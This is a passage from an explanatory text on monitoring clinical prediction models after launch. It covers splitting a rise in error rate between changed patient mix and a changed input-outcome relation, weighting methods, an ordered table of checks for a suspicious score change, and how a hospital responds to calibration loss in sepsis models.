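| Simple cases | 80% | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Complex cases | 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| All patients | 100% | 14% | 100% | 24% |

The overall error rate has risen by 10 points. To find the part due to different patients, apply the old error rates to the new mix:

0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% = 20%.

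The change of patients therefore accounts for 6 points, from 14% to 20%, and the changed relation for the other 4.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the new error rates to the old patient mix first gives 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 36% = 16.8%, which attributes 2.8 points to the changed relation and 7.2 to the change in patients. Both splits are valid, because complex cases became both more common and harder to predict, and part of the increase comes from the two changes together. Averaging the two orders gives 6.6 points for the patients and 3.4 for the relation. A report should state which method it used.

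A real record has too many inputs for such a table, so analysts can instead train a second model to tell old records from recent ones, and use its output to weight the old patients so that they resemble the recent ones. In the example, each old simple case gets a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and each old complex case 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, which again gives 20%. The method suits measures that average over patients, such as the error rate or the Brier score. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it needs a different calculation.

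Weighting fails for patients who had no counterpart in the earlier period. If 10% of recent patients have a new disease, such as COVID-19 in its first wave, the earlier period has no error rate to compare with theirs. The analyst can compare the other 90% between the two periods but has to report the new group separately.

The relation can also change without a fault in the model. In the septic shock example, the patients had the same findings as before but half as many events because treatment was successful, and the calculation would attribute the whole difference to a changed relation. It would do the same if patients had become frailer in a way that the record doesn't capture.

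The choice of inputs can determine whether a cause counts as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes or as a change of patients. Suppose doctors had treated a few such patients before the launch, and the analyst includes treatment among the inputs. If risk has not changed within either the treated or the untreated group, the relation is unchanged. The fall in events then counts as a change of patients, because more of them are now treated.

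### An order of checks for a suspicious change

A suspicious change may be an overnight rise in one patient's score or a fall in accuracy across a hospital. It makes sense to start with checks that are quick and could invalidate later ones. A patient with an alarming score still needs an immediate examination, whatever the state of the software checks.

| Check | What a clean result rules out | What remains possible |
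|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feed: missing values, delays, units and ranges across many patients | A broken interface or wrong units | A small bias, such as an analyser that reads 3% high |
| 2. Software version: model, thresholds and settings | A recorded update | An update that the supplier did not announce |
| 3. Rerun on stored reference cases | A change in how the software handles those cases | A change that affects only other kinds of patient, or a fault before the data reach the model |
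| 4. Repeat measurement | A single bad reading | An error that recurs each time, such as a misplaced electrode |
| 5. Independent clinical findings | A false alarm, if they confirm that the patient is worse | Early illness that the examination cannot yet detect |
| 6. Case mix | A change in recorded patient characteristics | A change that the record does not capture |
| 7. Treatment | An effect of treatment, if patients with similar care show the same gap | Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients |

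The first three checks take little time if the hospital has prepared for them. Staff need a fixed set of old records and the model's outputs for them at launch, including some close to the alert threshold, where a small change would turn an alert on or off. A frozen risk model should reproduce those outputs exactly, but a language model's answers may vary, so the hospital has to know how much they varied at launch. Regular reruns can reveal a change before anyone notices it at the bedside. The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, proposes retesting AI devices periodically, and less often if their outputs prove stable. This retesting would be separate from monitoring based on clinical outcomes.

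If the reference outputs have changed, the software is at least part of the problem, and analysing the case mix is of little use until someone has fixed the software. Otherwise, the next step is to examine the data and the patients.

For a single patient, the next step is to repeat the measurement and judge the new score against the repeatability coefficient. Independent clinical findings are those the model does not use, such as the patient's mental state or a scan. They must also be gathered independently of the score, because a doctor who has just seen an alert may look harder for signs of illness. For a hospital-wide change, reviewers can read a random sample of records without seeing the scores.

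Suppose the overnight patient's score has risen from 0.20 to 0.35. The feed, version and reference cases are all in order, and the score is 0.34 when the vital signs are repeated. If the patient is also newly confused, the rise is probably real. If the examination finds nothing new, the score may reflect either early illness or an input that distorts the score in this patient, and only further observation can distinguish the two.

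Case mix and treatment matter mainly for changes across many patients, and they are checked last because this requires outcome data and careful analysis. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If the overprediction is largest on wards that act on most of their alerts, successful treatment is a likely explanation. If it is just as large on wards that ignore the alerts, a fault in the model or an unrecorded change in the patients becomes more likely. Comparing wards this way gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because wards that act on alerts may differ in other ways.

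Some changes remain unexplained after all seven checks. If clinicians treated all 100 septic shock patients, the outcomes fit a correct model and a very effective treatment just as well as they fit a model that overstates risk and a less effective treatment. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside those records, such as a trial of the treatment or a group of patients whose scores were hidden from clinicians.

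Fosset and colleagues propose deciding in advance what to do at that point. If the model loses a little calibration and there is no sign of harm, the hospital would only continue monitoring. If the loss is larger and may affect patients, it would run a trial that checks both the corrected model and the patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, the hospital should pause the system until a full trial has shown that it works.

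In one illustration, a sepsis model loses calibration in patients aged 70 and over three months after launch. The hospital pauses alerts for that group, finds that a workflow change has altered the timing of the inputs, recalibrates the model and runs it silently for seven days before restarting alerts. Seven days is too short to confirm calibration for an outcome that takes two weeks to record. Finding the cause before recalibrating is essential, because if successful treatment had lowered the event rate, the same recalibration would have lowered the scores of patients who still needed treatment.
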